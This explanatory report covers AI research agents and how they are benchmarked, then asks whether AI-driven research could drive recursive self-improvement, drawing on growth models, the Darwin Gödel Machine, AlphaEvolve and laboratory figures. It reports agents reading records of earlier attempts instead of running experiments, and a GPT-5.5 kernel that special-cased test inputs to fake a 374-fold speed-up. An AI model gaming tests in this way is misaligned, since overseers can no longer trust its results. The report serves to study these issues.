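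In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts, when these were visible, rather than do the experiments. All tests of this kind face this practical problem. Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run to make sure that any discovery came from the agent's own experiments.

### Checking the evidence without an answer key

*TruthInsightBench* has 40 tasks, which come from 40 published studies in ten fields. An agent receives real data and a neutral goal, decides what to claim, and writes a report. An AI judge then checks the evidence for each claim instead of comparing the agent's conclusions with a published result, so a well-supported negative result or a finding that the original researchers missed can also score well.

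Four coding agents running on the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They earned about 35 of the 45 points for evidence that others can check and 8 or 9 of the 10 for novelty. But they earned only about 2 of the 15 points for controls, 1 or 2 of the 15 for showing that a result holds under reasonable changes in the analysis, and almost none of the 10 for confirming the result in another dataset.

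In the enzyme example, such an agent might report an unusual effect of the cold, publish all its calculations and never check whether the sensor drifts at low temperatures. The test can detect this omission even if no one knows the true answer. However, an AI judge awarded the points. The agents also all ran on one model, so the scores may not reflect what other models can do.

### Poor judgement and the streetlight effect

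Two failures recur in these studies. The first, which Du and Chung call judgement misalignment, is that agents and human researchers disagree about which results matter. The second is the streetlight effect, in which an agent chooses a question that is easy to investigate and then comes to treat it as important. The name comes from an old joke about a man who dropped his keys elsewhere but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

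To measure the first failure directly, Du and Chung asked one of the paper's authors to rate 24 research proposals from the planning task that didn't overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 18 of them (75 per cent) a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question.

That is one person's opinion, and the comparison was harsh because Du and Chung had left out the proposals that matched the paper, the ones its author was most likely to admire. They also had no human proposals to compare with the agents'. Researchers have plenty of dull ideas too, but they usually discard them before anyone else sees them. Testing whether agents have worse judgement would require mixing their proposals with ideas that human researchers had seriously considered, and hiding where each came from.

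The clearest example of the streetlight effect comes from Station's work on recurrent networks. The source paper explained how these networks represent and forget information. Station's agents had no assigned score, but they often tried to improve the networks' memory instead of explaining it, which gave them a score to optimise. They recovered only 7.4 per cent of the findings about how nonlinear networks suddenly drop old information.

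The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested similarly chose small artificial datasets, which are quick to produce and easy to control, over the messier real data that would have settled the question. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, noticed that an agent's hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting" each time it discarded one.

The two failures can occur separately. An agent may identify an important question but avoid it because it is hard, or it may work for days on a difficult question that nobody cares about. The AI reviews suggest that the models could identify at least some of the flaws in their papers, but their knowledge of good research practice had little effect on what they did next.

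### Better models or better environments

Newer models perform better in some of these tests. Scores in ARIA's invented worlds rose markedly over the six months to June 2026. The AI Scientist's own lenient reviewer also rated its papers higher with each generation of models. When Kirgis and colleagues ran their questions without extended reasoning, the papers were so poor that they didn't send them to the authors. But a strong model is evidently not enough, because AI Scientist-v2 recovered far fewer findings than Station even though it ran on the same models.

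Station is the best evidence that the research environment matters, but its advantage could have other causes. It combined three families of models, while each of the other systems used one. Meta Reflection also brought GPT-5.5's judgement to agents running on Gemini and Claude, so it changed the model as well as the environment. Du and Chung acknowledge that they can't attribute Station's success to its decentralised design.

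Most other attempts to improve agents by changing the tools and instructions around them have achieved little. The four coding agents in *TruthInsightBench* scored within two points of each other. In a separate ARIA test, where agents tried to find a good mixture of 40 compounds, letting them write code or keep notes on strategy helped surprisingly little. Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 study earlier failures and revise their agents' instructions, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples.

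These environments give an agent code, notes and better instructions to work with, while Station's Supervisor restricts what the agent may do. Such restrictions seem well suited to preventing the first mistake Kirgis and colleagues observed, abandoning a promising idea after one weak experiment. One of the Meta Reflection prompts also warns agents against spending their time proving that a doubtful method doesn't work, which is much like what the agent with the alarm question did.

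However, their agents also made the mistake of sticking with a weak approach once they had settled on it. A rule that forbids changes of direction for 60 ticks could make this worse. An agent needs to judge when to persist and when to stop, and a fixed period can't replace that judgement. Station's modest gains after tick 100 and the low ratings for its other proposals suggest that its rules improve persistence more than judgement.

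Neither Station nor the shadow evaluations used GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved five of the Erdős conjectures, so the failures may already be less severe. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models and more questions. To separate the effects of models and environments, they could run an older and a newer model both in Station and in ordinary agent software, using the same unpublished questions. With ten questions, that would take 40 runs, or up to $120,000 of model use at their budget of $3,000 per run. Human reviews would be harder to arrange, because each question needs authors willing to grade four papers before publishing their own.

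## Whether autonomous research leads to rapid self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do research that makes better AI systems, which then do the research better. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design even better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. His prediction contains three claims:

1. AI helps with AI research.
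2. The help compounds, because each improvement makes further improvements easier.
3. The compounding is fast.

A savings account shows why each claim needs its own evidence. The account pays interest, but the interest does not compound if the saver spends it every year. Even if the saver leaves it in the account, at 1 per cent a year the money takes about 70 years to double.

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways, according to a July note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development without people.

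### A model with one power

A simple model makes the rate of improvement depend on how capable AI systems already are:

rate of improvement = c × Aᵖ

Here A is capability, c stands for everything else research needs, such as people and computer chips, and p is the exponent that determines whether the help compounds. The table starts with A = 1 and c = 0.5 per year, both chosen only for illustration.

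| Power p | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16.00 | Infinite |

When the power is below one, capability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. At 0.5, the first doubling takes 1.7 years and the second 2.3. When the power is one, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 1.4 years. At 1.5, the first three doublings take 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 years, and they shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into four years. No real machine could do this, so something would run out first or the power would fall.

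After one year the three rows are almost the same, so early data can't easily show which one describes the world. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a more detailed model, in which a system can enter the self-amplifying range before anyone sees an acceleration. Fast progress is also not evidence that the help compounds. With a power of 0.5 and c = 5, capability reaches 12 in the first year, far more than in any row of the table, although its percentage growth is already slowing.

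To estimate the power, researchers would ideally hold the number of people and chips fixed and compare the rate of improvement at two levels of capability:

p = log(later rate / earlier rate) / log(later A / earlier A)

If doubling capability makes the rate of progress 1.5 times as high, the rate is proportional to capability raised to the power 0.58; if it makes the rate 2.5 times as high, the power is 1.32. This calculation holds staff and computing power fixed, but both have been growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. So much of the recent progress would have happened without any help from AI.

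Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, apply the model to the efficiency of algorithms, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to reach the same capability. They divide the power into two parts:

p = effect of earlier discoveries + effect through better AI researchers

The first part works the same way in any technology. Earlier discoveries supply tools for later ones, but they also use up the easy ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this part has been well below one, so steady growth has needed ever more researchers. If it were 0.4 for AI, the second part would have to exceed 0.6 before progress could speed up without additional people or chips, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration. Automation alone doesn't guarantee this, contrary to what Good assumed, because automated researchers also run out of easy ideas.

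### Code review and cell cultures

Research has many stages, and AI speeds up some more than others. If AI makes a share f of a research cycle run s times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Under Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, the part of a process that isn't accelerated limits the overall speed-up. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them run ten times faster. The cycle then takes 28 hours, 8 for the accelerated part and 20 for the rest, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI made the same part a hundred times faster, the whole cycle would run only about 4.8 times faster. The overall speed-up can never exceed 5, because the other 20 hours remain.

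Anthropic has already reached this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at the company now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The limit may be temporary, since AI systems could take over the reviewing too. The next slowest stage would then limit progress, and it might be a large training run, which faster review would not shorten.

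Physical experiments have a stricter limit. If each experiment takes 200 hours, perhaps because cells have to grow, a laboratory can run about 44 in sequence in a year of 8,760 hours. If scientists also spend 100 hours planning between experiments, it can run about 29. An AI system that planned instantly would bring the number back up to 44, an increase of about 50%, but making the system more intelligent would not raise it further.

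More laboratories can help if the possible experiments are known in advance. Suppose an enzyme stops working at one of 1,024 possible temperatures. One laboratory can test the middle temperature, discard half the range and repeat, which takes ten rounds, or 2,000 hours. Three laboratories can divide the range into four each time and finish in five rounds, 31 can finish in two, and 1,023 can finish in one.

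But some experiments can't be run in parallel, because nobody would think of them until an earlier one had finished. If the first round shows that a second, unknown molecule protects the enzyme, studying that molecule has to wait for the next round. Ten laboratories would run 440 experiments a year, but still in 44 rounds. AutoDNA's improvements also came over successive rounds, each planned from the result of the one before.

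The speed of physical research depends on what each experiment has to wait for. The crystal laboratory PoLARIS gets a result every six minutes, so it could complete 2,000 cycles in the time one 200-hour experiment takes.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a change helps instead of requiring a proof.

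Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that gives it tools and instructions. It then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
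4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop 80 times. On SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. For example, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at a task and picking the best one.

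The researchers tested whether the improvements helped the agents improve further by running a version in which the original agent made every modification. That version's gains soon levelled off, while the full system continued to improve. This is some evidence for the second claim, that the help compounds, but the experiment was small. It doesn't show acceleration, which would require each round of changes to bring larger gains than the one before. A version that had no archive and always modified its latest agent also did worse, because one bad change made the next improvement harder.

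The benchmark scores may be inflated because the system used the same tasks to choose the best of many agents. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Still, the improvements carried over to other tests and models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When both agents ran on a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench and the original scored 19 per cent.

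The system improved the tools around its language model but never changed the model. It also couldn't alter the search procedure, including the rule for choosing parents. A single run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the model to future work because it would need far more computing power.

Other systems avoid some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring whole family lines of agents. This addresses a weakness in the original search, since an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants. In the SWE-bench run, the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored lower than its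 parent.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs by testing a language model's proposals, has improved the computing that produces its own language model. The figures are Google's own. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company reports four main results:

- It sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.
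- It sped up another routine, FlashAttention, by up to 32.5 per cent.
- Its method of assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- It removed unnecessary parts of an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, Google's own AI chip.

The first result illustrates Amdahl's law. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 per cent less time. If this cut total training time by 1 per cent, the routine must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of the total, so even an instantaneous version would save no more than that. Halving Gemini's training time would take nearly 70 successive reductions of 1 per cent.

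Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers were regularly using AlphaEvolve in TPU design. The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep in fast memory, whereas an earlier human effort took months. The first claim, that AI helps with AI research, is therefore well supported. But a two-day search can produce a gain of only 1 per cent, so the speed of the search does not show how much faster AI progresses.

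People still define the score for all these tasks. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest entry in which agents wrote the kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips), while people chose the objective, the tests and the rules for accepting a result. When a test has a gap, agents may exploit it. *JustGoal* (2026) cites a kernel by GPT-5.5 that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero. For input sizes it recognised from the tests, the kernel returned the input unchanged and appeared to run 374 times faster. In a self-improving system, such a mistake could become part of the next generation and affect everything built on it.

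Agents do less well once people have made the obvious improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement had taken people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions.

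Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that can reach only the low apples. The robot speeds up the harvest until it has picked everything within reach, and then ten more robots of the same height won't help. A taller robot would, so the analogy allows for compounding if the apples help people build taller robots quickly enough.

### What the laboratories measured in 2026

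Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Outsiders can rarely check that evidence. All the figures in the table are self-reported, by companies or by workers. Cunningham and colleagues collected the last four.

| Measure | Reported figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
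| Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic's index |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own speed-up | About 4 times | Staff survey |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic's records |
| Technical workers' estimate of their own speed-up | 1.4 to 2 times | METR survey |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

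Anthropic's index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates. None was at AL5, where a system would also find the problem and put the solution into use by itself.

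Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is too large to be only rating error, but the exact share means little without an outside check.

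The index measures who does the work, not how fast the field advances. It is therefore compatible with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, which reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. If the 26 per cent had taken 26 per cent of the time and now took none, research as a whole would be only 1.35 times faster. Even a real fourfold speed-up of individual tasks would have to apply to two thirds of the research cycle to double its pace.

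In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such an intern speeds up carrying out research but not choosing the questions, which agents did poorly in independent tests.

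OpenAI's researchers use such agents much more than before. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a chart from OpenAI's report in which the median researcher's daily spending on the agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that researchers value the agents' help, but it doesn't measure research output.

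### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the help is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiplied three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research is the ratio of how fast algorithms improve to how fast research effort grows. The economists assumed that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. For the third number, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one, or about 4.5 points each time compute doubles. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

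Nobody has properly measured the second number, which is how much each additional index point raises research effort. For the product to exceed 1, the increase must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

To compare this with experience, they used the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

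On these figures, the product is about 0.6. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to another 0.6 per cent, then 0.36, and so on, totalling about 2.5 per cent, so the loop amplifies progress but fades out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares the product to the "reproduction number" of an epidemic, which grows only if each case causes more than one new case.

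Different assumptions easily overturn the estimate. If the real speed-up was twofold, which seems more likely than fourfold, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent a point. But the average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient every year, rather than three times. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the reported 9 per cent.

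The calculation is therefore more useful as a guide to what to measure than as evidence that research isn't accelerating. The economists call it very rough and think the effect has been growing. They ask companies to publish how much computing went into each model since 2024, how research spending is divided among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. The best test would be a randomised trial that gave some research teams a newer model and others an older one. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

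### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the risk that AI development could become too fast to control. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, the paper cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Clark had earlier estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

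These forecasts deserve attention, partly because several of the people making them can see unpublished results. But Pachocki and Clark work for companies that benefit if people expect their products to become extremely powerful. The main limitation is that extrapolating task length supports the first claim, that AI will help a great deal, but leaves the power in the model unknown. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, experts put the chance that growth in effective computing (computing multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would triple by 2029 at 20 per cent, and forecasters with strong records put it at 8 per cent.

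The writer Ramez Naam argues the other side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on tasks from its real research as flat. This is a fair objection to the claim that an explosion has begun, since we would expect better results if AI were already improving itself rapidly. It is weaker as a forecast, because scores can stay flat while models master parts of a task, then rise quickly once they can complete the whole. The three curves in the model also look almost identical in their early years.

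Both sides can accept the published numbers and still expect different futures because they disagree about which bottlenecks will last. In early 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. By August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The count has grown roughly as predicted, but an agent that completes one coding task is not equal to a researcher, and all these agents share the same chips.

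Computing power may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. An estimated 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI systems give a laboratory ten times as many ideas but each still needs an experiment, the laboratory has to wait for chips to test them. Better judgement about which experiments to run would ease the shortage, but current agents are weak at this. Data may also be a limit, especially for skills that no program can score.

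Revenue from AI can ease some of these limits. More capable AI earns more, which pays for the chips and data that make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could produce an acceleration even if the loop in which AI improves algorithms is too weak to do so on its own, though they expect it to be slower. Building data centres takes time and requires permission, and local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

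According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI continues to make research more efficient while people choose its direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people. Anthropic places itself on the second path and considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. The lack of flattening is weak evidence against a stall, since curves that eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. But in its note, METR doesn't consider any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, so it doesn't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

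Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, reject the aim of removing people from the loop. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to analysing failures, and to create benchmarks and training data for that skill. They argue that this would be faster than autonomous self-improvement because people and AI are good at different things, and because the large advances in AI have combined new methods with new data after many dead ends. They argue that it would also be safer, since people could correct the direction at every stage.

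The argument from speed is convincing for systems that abandon good ideas after one weak experiment, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did, but it becomes less convincing as AI improves. If people remain responsible for a fifth of the research cycle and work no faster, progress can never be more than five times as fast, and a competitor who removes them faces no such limit. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, so at some point their argument will have to rest on safety alone. It may still be right then, because a research loop that people understand could be worth the lost speed. However, a company would have to accept the delay, or governments would have to require it.

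### Whether the loop needs simulators or robots

Almost all the evidence for self-improvement comes from software research, where agents need neither robots nor a simulator. An agent that edits its own code or speeds up a kernel can run the actual program. An AI system could therefore complete the fourth step without having taken the first or second.

Software research does have an equivalent of the simulator, which is the small experiment. Training a leading model is too expensive to repeat for every idea, so researchers test ideas on small models and hope that the results carry over. They often don't carry over exactly. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that improvements in algorithms have reduced the computing needed for training 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. An extreme model shows why this could matter for self-improvement:

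capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing available for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing more unless T also increases. The real relationship is probably less extreme, and researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models only because they expected to have large computers. But if the formula is even partly right, self-improvement through software alone would slow down without new hardware.

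Improving hardware requires physical work. AlphaEvolve can redesign a circuit on a computer, but a factory still has to make the chip, and people have to build the data centre and supply it with power. Robots with general skills could eventually speed up that work. They would then contribute to self-improvement as builders and factory workers, rather than as scientists as in the four-step argument.

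Even if AI systems rapidly improve their own software, much of science might not speed up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Self-improvement requires only the narrow ones. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, with fast progress in mathematics, software and other subjects where a program can check the answer, and slow progress elsewhere. But the improvements might also help other fields. For example, an AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and a laboratory robot could then learn a new procedure from a handful of attempts.

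Such a system would still wait 200 hours for a 200-hour experiment, but it might need fewer experiments. A scientist who needs 20 successive experiments to settle a question waits 4,000 hours, while a system that chose its experiments well enough to settle it in five would wait 1,000. That fourfold gain would come entirely from better judgement about what to test, which agents can't practise on tasks where somebody else has chosen the question.
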